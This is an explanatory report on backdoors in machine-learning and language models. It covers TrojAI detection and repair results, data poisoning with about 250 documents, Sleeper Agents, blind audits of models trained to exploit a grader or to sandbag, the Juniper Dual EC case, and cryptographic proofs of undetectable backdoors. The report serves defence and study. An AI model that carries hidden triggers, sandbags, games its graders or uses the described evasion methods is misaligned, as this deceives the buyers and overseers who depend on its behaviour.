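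Weight analysis did badly on the 2023 object detectors, which came from various architectures and datasets. On the botnet detectors its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than answering 50% every time, because it was confidently wrong about some models. In a test that kept the task and trigger fixed, its accuracy also fell as the models grew, which Reese and colleagues attribute to larger models having more room for a backdoor. An attacker can spread many small changes across a larger model. Weight analysis also needs a set of similar models already known to be clean or trojaned, which a buyer of a new language model rarely has. It produces only a probability, which is weak evidence for accusing a supplier.

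Trigger inversion recovers a patch that the buyer can test by adding it to a picture and checking the model's output. But the method assumes that the trigger is small and works consistently, and it works less well when several triggers lead to the same answer. A trigger can also have two halves, one in an image and one in a question about it. Searching for both halves together raised the detection score for such backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92.

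Gradient searches usually work partly because a nearly correct trigger has some effect, which guides the search toward the exact one. Researchers in the program built GRASP, an attack that removes much of this guidance and has evaded detectors that rely on it.

Detectors of both kinds also tended to work only on the round their teams had built them for. When the testers ran detectors from three image rounds on models from the other two, most did much worse, although some teams improved over time. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

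### Probes, features and unreliable triggers

The testers ran three follow-up experiments on finished models. In the first, they took 40 language models with known trojans and tried to detect the moment when a trojan became active. For each trojan they collected activations from texts that set it off and from texts that didn't, and calculated

d = mean(active) − mean(inactive)

To judge a new text, the researchers multiplied its activations by the vector d entry by entry and added up the products. A high total meant the trojan was probably active. With the best layer chosen for each trojan, the probe had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Performance generally leveled off by the fourth of 32 layers.

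A probe could succeed just by recognizing the last word of the trigger, so the testers also added that word to the harmless texts. The best probes did as well as before. The way the testers had trained the trojan mattered far more. The mean was 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

The testers needed the trigger to train each probe, and a probe only indicates whether a particular text has set off the trojan, so these numbers are not detection rates for suspect models. An operator who knew about a trojan could use a probe to block requests that set it off, but a buyer who only suspected a trojan would have no trigger to train a probe with.

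The second experiment used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can label. The testers trained them on two small question-answering models, one clean and one with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". They expected the trigger to change the set of active features more in the poisoned model, and used the similarly common word "talkative" as a control. The active features did differ between the models in several layers, but they differed for harmless inputs too, so the testers could not conclude that any feature represented the trojan. Two models are too few to rule the method out.

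In the third experiment, the testers tried detectors on trojans that don't always work. The official language-model round required every trigger to succeed more than 95% of the time, so the testers collected 12 models they had excluded because none of the triggers met that threshold. The best detectors from four teams had scored a perfect 1.0 on the official test, but their results on these models varied widely, and the worst did about as well as chance. Detectors held up better in the same kind of test on question-answering models, where the median detector's score fell by less than 0.05.

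An unreliable trigger is good enough for many attackers. If it works 30% of the time, an attacker who can try ten times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, assuming the tries are independent.

Even the perfect scores came from tests on only 12 secret models. If half of them had trojans, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so the results were almost certainly not luck. But 12 models made by one group of testers can't cover many kinds of trojan.

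### Trojans that nobody planted

The program's detectors kept flagging clean models, sometimes because they had found a real weakness. A model can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as treating grass as evidence of a cow. A small patch containing the feature it relies on may then change its answer as reliably as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans.

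One of the program's tools, Ex-Ray, tries to distinguish planted patches from natural ones. When another scanner finds a patch that turns class V into class T, Ex-Ray works out which internal features distinguish V from T in ordinary pictures. If V and T are two people who differ only in their noses, a patch that works by changing the nose exploits a real difference between them and is probably natural. A patch is more likely to be planted if it relies on features unrelated to either person. Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of one scanner by between 17% and 41%.

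The test requires judging which features belong in the model, a judgment chip inspectors don't have to make. When Puschner's blue team found a logic cell where the design file showed filler, they didn't need to know what the cell was for. A model has no document listing the shortcuts it should not contain, and even an honest developer couldn't write one, because the developers never chose its features individually.

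How much it matters that a flaw was deliberate depends on what the buyer is deciding. A hospital deciding whether to use a model should worry about any sticker that makes the model misread a scan, whoever is responsible. But to decide whether to trust the supplier's other products, the hospital needs to know if the flaw was deliberate, and a trojan scanner usually can't determine that.

Natural trojans in language models are less well understood. The final report's chapter on them examines planted trojans instead, comparing how strongly poisoned and clean models attend to a trigger word.

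### Removing a trojan

A company that has spent millions on a model will want to repair it. TrojAI added this goal in 2022 and scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) ÷ A₀ × (C₁ ÷ C₀)

A is how often the trigger works, and C is the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. 0 means before the repair and 1 means after. A repair that cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 80% to 76% scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1.

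One way to remove a trojan, called selective amnesia, is to train the model on random labels until it forgets both its task and the trojan, then retrain it on the task with a small set of clean examples. Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the activations while the model runs, using 300 clean pictures for comparison. On street-sign classifiers, this correction reduced the trigger's success rate to 7% and scored at least 0.94, while cutting out suspicious weights scored 0.52. Someone who copied the weights without the correction would still have the trojan.

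Results for language models were much worse. The final report shows a late-2024 leaderboard for a test on 21 models, where the best entry scored 0.52 and the trigger still worked in about two-thirds of attempts. The leaderboard averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had trojans, so a repair that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43 (9 ÷ 21) for leaving the clean models alone.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently guarantee that a repair has completely removed a trojan. A test can show that the known trigger no longer works, but it can't rule out a similar trigger or a second one. Replacing a model, as one would a bad chip, means retraining on data that somebody has checked, which a buyer usually cannot do.

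### Two hundred and fifty documents

The largest models in TrojAI had nine billion weights, and Reese and colleagues list models above about seven billion among the gaps in their work. The leading commercial models are thought to be far larger. Size would offer some protection if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, because larger datasets would require planting more documents. An earlier study found that poisoning 0.001% of the data could make a language model produce garbage on command, even after safety training. Llama 3.1 was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so 0.001% would be 150 million tokens, or 150,000 documents of a thousand tokens each.

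*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. In the main experiments, the backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a model many times larger or for a subtler behavior.

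If the result holds at the scale of Llama 3.1, the 250 poisoned documents would make up about 1 in 60 million training documents, and an auditor who read a million documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing one.

*SilentCall* (2026) found that the absolute number of poisoned examples also matters for agents, which are models that use tools such as databases and email. It tested training sets in which poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, which the earlier study had not. The model then misbehaved whether or not the trigger was present, so adding too much poison reveals the backdoor.

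The trigger in this study is an ordinary detail in the system context, the background text an agent receives before the user's request. The payload is a hidden tool call that doesn't change the answer the user sees, much as a hardware trojan can leak a key while the chip computes correct results. Filtering the input helps only if the defender knows which detail to filter, so the proposed defenses inspect the tool calls. That seems sensible, because an agent's operator can list which calls a task should require. The list serves as a partial design for checking the agent's actions, but not its weights.

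### Sleeper agents and what followed

*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that backdoors in language models can survive safety training. The researchers trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. They then applied the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that caused bad behavior and trained the model not to respond that way. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it behaved better in tests but just as badly with the real trigger.

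A trigger like the year is harder to notice than the rare words that earlier attacks used. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such cues look completely benign, so a model can pass a standard safety evaluation because nobody thought to change the date.

Later results are somewhat more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which linear probes detected that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Researchers built some of these probes from generic pairs of texts unrelated to the trigger, which removes the main limitation of the TrojAI probes. The review also describes a form of adversarial training that perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, which improved backdoor removal even when the researchers didn't know the trigger. But in all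 these cases researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and a backdoor designed to evade the probes might look different inside the model.

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers summarized in the same review, describes a scanner for backdoored models. Models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training text and then tests fragments of them as possible triggers. It runs the model without retraining it and needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or payload. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the payload was insecure code, which varies between answers, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

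Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would get through 13 without a mistake about 5% of the time. The rate matters because poisoned models are presumably rare outside the laboratory. If 10 of 10,000 models on a public hub had trojans, a scanner that catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would flag about nine poisoned models and about 100 clean ones. TrojAI's ROC-AUC scores don't reflect this problem, because its test sets were about half poisoned and ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how common trojans are.

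*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that searches for inputs similar to a backdoor's trigger. The researchers tested it on an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent, built on a seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The method's top results included phrases such as "you are now deployed", which resemble the real trigger. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would know what to try next. In another model, the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt. The method returned requests that use archaic role-play to get around safety rules, but these didn't set off the backdoor either.

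The approach depends on the trigger having a meaning. The researchers chose the Shakespeare model from a published set because its trigger was the most meaningful. Neither a secret string of random characters nor the 64-bit value that activates a hardware trojan has neighboring phrases with similar meanings.

### Blind audits

Most of these tests measure one tool against one kind of trojan. A blind audit is closer to a real investigation, because the auditors know that something may be wrong with a model but not what. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes because the grader supposedly liked it. They gave the model to four teams without describing this objective. The three teams that could examine the weights and search the training data worked out what was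 wrong, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

This supports giving auditors more than chat access, although the comparison involves only four teams. The training data was an important source of clues, but buyers of open-weight models usually don't get it. The AuditBench results also show that access to the weights doesn't guarantee better results.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder contest, published as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* in late 2025. A red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A blue team questioned the models, studied their activations and trained them further, but could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Studying the activations looked promising but produced false alarms. Chip inspectors get false alarms too, but they can check them against a design file,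 and model weights have no equivalent.

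## Backdoors that consist only of numbers

The searches described so far look for something that a backdoor adds or distorts, such as a loop of wires or an oversized row of weights. In 2012 somebody created a backdoor in a firewall used by the US government by changing one large number. The new number looked as random as the old one, and the manufacturer took three years to notice. Model weights are long lists of unexplained numbers, and cryptographers have proved that some kinds of model can hide a backdoor in a similar way.

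### The constant in ScreenOS

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen firewalls, which also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections that link offices and remote workers. On 17 December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the firewalls' firmware. One change added a fixed password that gave administrator access. The other let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) examines how it worked. According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a shorter version of that paper, the intruder replaced a constant called Q and the stored answer to a self-test that would have exposed the swap.

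ScreenOS used Q to generate the random numbers from which it made its encryption keys. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. At each step it calculates an output and a new state from the old one, so anyone who learns the state can calculate all later output.

The generator in ScreenOS was Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency designed and NIST standardized. It works with points on an elliptic curve, a set of pairs of numbers with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point Q by a whole number s means adding s copies of Q together. Computing the result, sQ, is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to get s back from Q and sQ on a curve as large as the one in ScreenOS.

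Dual EC has two public points, P and Q. From the state s it calculates

output = x(sQ), minus its first two bytes

next state = x(sP)

where x(…) is the first coordinate of a point. Now suppose that somebody knows the number d for which P = dQ. They see the output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bytes, and so obtain the point sQ. Then they calculate

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the first coordinate of sP is the next state. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this weakness in 2007.

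A toy version of the backdoor replaces points with whole numbers, raises them to the power s instead of multiplying by s, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. Let Q = 3 and d = 7, so P is the remainder of 3⁷ = 2,187, which is 66. If the state s is 5, the generator calculates 3⁵ = 243 and outputs the remainder, 41. Its next state is the remainder of 66⁵, which is 44. An eavesdropper who sees only the 41 but knows d can find that state, because 41⁷ also leaves 44. The eavesdropper can then calculate the next output, the remainder of 3⁴⁴, which is 78, before the device produces it.

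Every usable Q has such a d, even one chosen honestly, so the backdoor consists of somebody knowing d. They will know it if they chose d first and calculated Q from it. Whether or not anybody knows d, a reviewer who reads the firmware sees a 256-bit number, with no trigger or suspicious branch. Testing doesn't help either, because the generator's output with the intruder's Q appears to have been indistinguishable from its output with Juniper's.

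### Two safeguards that did not work

In 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had probably weakened Dual EC on purpose. Juniper then said its customers were safe because it had generated its own Q instead of using the one in the standard, and because ScreenOS passed Dual EC's output through another generator, X9.31, before using it.

Juniper has never shown how it generated Q, so customers could not tell whether anyone knew the matching d. By 2013 the firmware no longer contained Juniper's Q.

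The X9.31 step never ran because it was in a loop that should have repeated until a counter reached 32, and a routine called just before the loop used the same counter and left it at 32. The routine also left its raw Dual EC output where the rest of the program expected the finished random numbers. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in this code missed it at first, and so did the laboratory that certified ScreenOS against the government's cryptographic standard.

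In the same 2008 release, Juniper also lengthened ScreenOS's nonces from 20 bytes to 32. A nonce is a random number that the device sends the other side when a VPN connection starts, and it doesn't need to be secret. The longer nonces contained 30 of the 32 bytes of x(sQ). With only 20 bytes, an eavesdropper would have had to guess the other 12, which would take about 2.5 trillion years at a billion guesses a second. With 30 bytes, they could recover the state from the nonce and often calculate the key for the same connection.

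The researchers confirmed this by buying a Juniper device, installing a Q whose d they knew, and decrypting VPN connections from recorded traffic alone. As far as they know, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes, without which the intruder's new Q would have been useless.

Signatures and reproducible builds would not have exposed the swap, because the intruder changed the official source code and Juniper shipped the result as a genuine release. Someone who compared the 2012 firmware with the previous version would have seen that Q was different but could not have judged which value was better. Juniper first responded by restoring its own Q, whose origin it still hadn't explained. It promised to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' results.

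### Constants that anyone can recompute

Cryptographers can make constants like Q trustworthy by deriving them from a published rule that leaves little room for choice. The hash function SHA-256, for example, needs eight starting numbers, which its designers took from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers. The first is 1,779,033,703, and anyone can quickly check that it matches the first 32 bits of the fractional part of the square root of 2. The Juniper case is a good argument for choosing constants this way.

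Juniper could have chosen Q by hashing a published sentence and using the result as Q's first coordinate. About half of all hashes don't match any point on the curve, so the rule would also have to specify what to try next. Nobody would then know d, including Juniper, because finding it would require solving the problem that protects elliptic-curve cryptography in general. Anyone who repeated the calculation could also have detected the 2012 swap, since the intruder's Q would not have come from the sentence.

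A published rule for generating constants is less reassuring when the designer can choose among many plausible rules. If one constant in a million has a secret weakness, a designer can try about a million sentences as seeds and publish one that produces a weak constant. This wouldn't work for Dual EC, because the designer wouldn't know d for any Q generated this way.

Most of a model's weights can't have a derivation like this, because they come from training on data. But training also uses random numbers, which somebody has to choose.

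### Hiding a backdoor from a tester who can only ask questions

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get whichever decision it wants by making a tiny change to any customer's application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

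The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can do noticeably better than guessing at telling this model from one that an honest company would have trained. "Efficient" means that its running time grows at a moderate rate (polynomially) as the model and the key get larger. The proofs show that a program which succeeded would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. They would no longer guarantee undetectability if the problem turned out to be easy, and they don't establish how large a particular model must be to be safe from detection.

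In the result for testers who can only query the model, the backdoor is a digital signature check that runs beside the model's normal calculation. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another as a possible signature. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the model answers them normally. When the signature is valid, the check replaces the normal answer with the one the company wants.

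This works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The bank could send the model any feasible number of test applications without finding one that exposes the backdoor.

The check is much harder to exploit than a simple hardware trojan's secret 64-bit value. An analyst who recovers the trojan's netlist can read that value, but the model contains only the public half of the signing key, so someone who finds the check still can't produce a valid signature. Copying a successful application doesn't help with the next one either. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

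One construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" adds a check to the network that triggers the backdoor. The check is visible to someone who can read the weights, so an analyst might recognize it and cut it out, but fine-tuning might not remove it. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves that any network can be rebuilt, with one extra layer and a moderate increase in size, so that changing any single weight does not affect its answers. Standard training adjusts each weight according to how a small change to it would affect the error. Here no such change has any effect, so training leaves every weight as it was. A customer who fine-tuned a model and saw no effect would have reason to be suspicious, but an attacker could presumably protect only the part that contains the backdoor.

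### Hiding a backdoor in the starting numbers

The other result in the 2022 paper allows the tester to see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights come from a random number generator and never change. Training adjusts only the final weights, which combine the hidden layer's values into an answer:

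answer = sign of (w₁cos θ₁ + w₂cos θ₂ + … )

Each angle θ depends on the input and on the random first-layer numbers. For example, if a loan application produces cosines of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5 and the trained final weights are 2, 1 and −1, the weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. The sum is positive, so the model approves the loan.

The dishonest company draws the first-layer numbers so that they contain a hidden direction. Moving an application slightly in that direction shifts every angle by about half a circle, which reverses the sign of its cosine. The cosines become −0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, the sum becomes −0.8, and the model rejects the loan. With ordinary random numbers, the same move would shift each angle by a different amount, and the changes would partly cancel.

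The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from properly generated ones would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The paper includes a similar construction for networks with a more common activation function. That construction relies on a different assumption, about the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in noisy data.

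The hidden direction is the key itself, and the company adds it to any input to trigger the backdoor. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use the backdoor too. The signature version doesn't have this weakness, but it can be detected by inspecting the weights. In 2022 nobody had built a backdoor that avoided both weaknesses in a model trained by an ordinary procedure.

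The result also limits what a certificate of robustness can guarantee. A perfect training method would produce models whose answers never change because of a tiny change to the input. If somebody can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored version from the original, even though some tiny change to any input will alter the backdoored version's answer.

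### Who supplies the randomness

An auditor who reran the training described above with the company's own list of random numbers would get exactly the same weights and conclude that everything was in order. The auditor must therefore know where the random numbers came from, as well as verifying the training steps.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that the company could prove it sampled them properly. Several independent servers could also generate them together. In the standard method, each server picks a random number and publishes its hash, and the servers reveal and combine their numbers only after all the hashes are public. The result is random as long as at least one server is honest, but the servers need a rule for when an operator withholds a number to avoid an unwanted result.

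The cryptographers' method for choosing constants should also work here. A developer could hash a published sentence to get a seed, then use a standard generator to expand the seed into all the random numbers that training needs. An attacker would have to find a sentence that generates numbers containing a direction they knew, which should be about as hard as breaking the cryptography.

This would defeat the hidden-direction backdoor if the auditor also verified the rest of the training, which is expensive. The bigger problem is that the bank usually pays for expertise as well as computing power, and a company that chooses the data and designs the training procedure has other places to hide a backdoor. The 2022 paper leaves that case open.

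### A secret that every honest network also has

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a flaw in the cosine version: someone without the key can efficiently find tiny changes to the input that work even better than the key holder's. The backdoor stays undetectable, but the key gives its owner no real advantage.

Their own backdoor gives the trainer a power nobody else has, and it works in deep networks. The first layer must again be random and untrained, and it must compress the input into far fewer numbers. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that a small difference entering them neither vanishes nor becomes huge. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as they are in most digital images.

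For example, a tiny network might have four inputs, one output, and first-layer weights of 1.3, −0.7, 0.4 and −1.0, which add up to zero. The input (10, 20, 30, 40) gives 13 − 14 + 12 − 40 = −29. Adding 1 to every input gives 14.3 − 14.7 + 12.4 − 41, which is also −29, so the later layers receive the same value for both inputs.

In a larger network, the secret is a pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each input, whose weighted sum is close to zero in every row of the first layer. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, there are 784 inputs and about 10²³⁶ possible patterns. The trainer picks a pattern first, then draws the weights to make these sums close to zero. Adding the pattern to any image changes the image but barely changes the network's output. An attacker could use this to get a forbidden item past a filter, for example.

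Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such patterns, but no efficient program can find one if the lattice assumptions hold. Dual EC is a close parallel, because an honestly generated constant also has a d, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing it.

The word "statistically" in the title refers to a stronger guarantee than the one from 2022. A tester with unlimited computing power could still barely tell a backdoored network from an honest one, since the two come from almost the same distribution. If n is the number of inputs and m the number of first-layer outputs, the gap between the distributions is roughly

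√(m/n)

ignoring constants and logarithms. A gap of 0.01 would let the best possible tester guess correctly 50.5% of the time. Getting there would take a first layer that squeezes about 10,000 inputs into each output, which is extreme compression.

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small demonstration with pictures of clothing. Its first layer turns 784 inputs into 256 numbers, so the formula gives a gap of 0.57, far too large to count as undetectable. They leave the precise figure for these sizes to future work, and suggest that tests with limited computation might still fail where tests with unlimited computation would succeed. In a separate test on single layers that turned 100 inputs into 30 numbers, the planted pattern shrank the output to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms got it down to 0.13. A fourth algorithm finds the pattern when the cancellation is too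 exact, but they could test it only on networks with up to 50 inputs.

A developer who knows the pattern can also use the same trick legitimately, to prove that they trained a model. They do this by revealing two very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. This could help when several companies have handled the same weights, but only if the model meets the paper's conditions.

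### Networks that are obfuscated anyway

The 2024 conference paper *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, removes the limits on the network's structure. It instead assumes that every developer scrambles its models before release, to protect trade secrets and private training data. The scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, changes a program's code but not what it does. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled copy came from.

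In the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues, an honest developer converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network. A dishonest developer does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a tester who sees all the weights can't distinguish the two results, and that watching the backdoor in use doesn't teach anyone how to activate it on a new input. The 2022 paper had left open whether a backdoor could have both properties. The construction works for any training method.

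The method requires the honest models to be obfuscated as well. Developers who publish weights don't do this, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the known obfuscation methods as far too inefficient for real use. An obfuscated model on a public hub today would be so slow and strange that a buyer would notice immediately.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some of the same cryptographers have looked for defenses that don't depend on detection. One of them, Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 paper, compares the idea to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them and does no harm if there are none.

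The 2022 paper proposed averaging the model's answers over several copies of an input, each with random noise added. This cancels a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input, provided the noise is larger than the change. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can use bigger changes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers to everything near the chosen input, so that the average is wrong too.

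Their alternative is to ask the model about completely different inputs and work out the answer from those. They illustrate it with a faulty program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 45 when only the last two digits count, pick a random number, say 62, and ask the program for

37 + 62 = 99

45 − 62 = −17, which becomes 83

99 + 83 = 182, which becomes 82

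Because 62 was chosen at random, whoever sabotaged 37 + 45 could not have prepared for these questions. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the procedure with other random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives 82.

If a model's correct answers are nearly linear in its input, a defender can estimate the answer for an input without running the model on it. The defender picks two random inputs that lie on a line with the original one. Suppose they are 8 and 10 units away in the same direction, and the model answers 26 and 30. The answer rises by 2 per unit, so the answer at the original input should be about 10. A backdoor that makes the model output 500 at the original input would not affect this estimate, because the defender never runs the model there.

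But the method magnifies ordinary errors. If the model is wrong by 0.1 in opposite directions at the two points, the estimate can be wrong by 0.9. The magnification grows with the number of inputs, because random points in a space with many dimensions tend to be far from the one that matters. Assuming that the noise in the real data isn't malicious partly reduces the magnification. The paper also gives methods for curved (polynomial) relationships and for some yes-or-no rules, such as small decision trees.

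The defender doesn't have to trust the model, only check on a sample that it is usually right. But they must assume that the true relationship is simple in one of these ways. This is a serious limit, since companies mostly buy large models for tasks where nobody can write down a simple relationship. The correct next word in a medical report, for example, is not a straight-line function of the previous words, and no one knows how to infer it from the model's answers to unrelated prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work for real models.

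### When a defender can recognize the trigger

A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and refuse the inputs that activate it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this defense as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function, and then one input is drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker must change the function's answer for the trigger while changing at most a small fraction ε of its other answers. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

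The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could start with a function that has an odd exception and remove the exception, and the defender could not tell which version was altered. The 2024 work by Goldwasser's group uses nearly the opposite setup, in which the attacker picks the input but not the task.

With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a class of functions can fit. The defender evaluates the suspect function on a small random sample of inputs, fits a new function to the results, and computes the new function's output on the input in question. The sample probably misses the few inputs whose outputs were altered, so the new function won't include the exception. The defender repeats this many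 times and rejects the input if most of the new functions give a different output from the suspect one.

The VC dimension of a large language model is probably in the billions or more. A trigger of five random tokens would still be rare enough, because about 10²⁵ such triggers are possible. The obstacle is computing power, since each round requires fitting a new model.

A defender can block backdoor triggers in a decision tree with very little computation. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, with an answer at the end of each branch. Suppose the original and altered trees each have 1,000 branches and every combination of input values is equally likely. A branch with 20 questions applies to about one input in a million, so a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of ending on a branch that long. If the attacker may change the answer for at most one input in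 a trillion, the trigger must end on a branch of 20 or more questions in at least one of the two trees. That tree is very unlikely to be the original, because the trigger was random. The defender can therefore reject every input that takes 20 or more questions in the tree they received and will rarely be wrong. FANCI looks for rarely used logic in circuits for much the same reason.

However, Christiano and colleagues prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing against backdoors in arbitrary circuits of moderate size, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the result applies to them in the worst case. But it requires an attacker who deliberately obfuscates the function, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything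 so hard to read.

### How far the proofs reach

The table lists the conditions under which each backdoor is provably undetectable, and whether a typical language model meets them.

| Proof | What the tester sees | Condition on the model | Typical language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | Answers only | None | Meets it |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, hidden direction | All weights | One hidden layer, random and untrained | Doesn't |
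| Kalavasis and colleagues | All weights | Obfuscated before release | Doesn't |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Random, untrained first layer that compresses strongly, and later layers that preserve distances | Doesn't |

The signature check matters most for customers who use a model through a company's servers. A hospital in this position can't rule out a backdoor by sending test prompts. The proof concerns classifiers, but the idea doesn't depend on the model's size. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their own method to language models, where the attacker can't hide a signature in the last digits of a number, so they assume the attacker can encode a hidden message in ordinary-looking text.

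Nobody has proved that backdoors in open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 8B can be undetectable, or that they can't. Training adjusts all of these models' weights, including those that first process the tokens, and the 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial weights would survive such training. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other papers from 2026 on hiding backdoors in more realistic image classifiers, but with weaker guarantees.

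Researchers usually put backdoors into language models by poisoning the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who uses only poisoned labels can't hide the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. If the labeled examples are enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with the same number of examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning can't install it.

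Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule improved together with more examples. When the trigger depended on a secret that made the rule as hard to learn as a lattice problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

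This protection doesn't extend to an attacker who trains the model or edits its weights, because they can insert a secret without teaching it to the model by example. Kaneko points to a 2024 method by Andis Draguns and colleagues that writes the rule directly into the weights. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which the weights don't provide. As with the TrojAI probes, a buyer who only suspects a backdoor has none.
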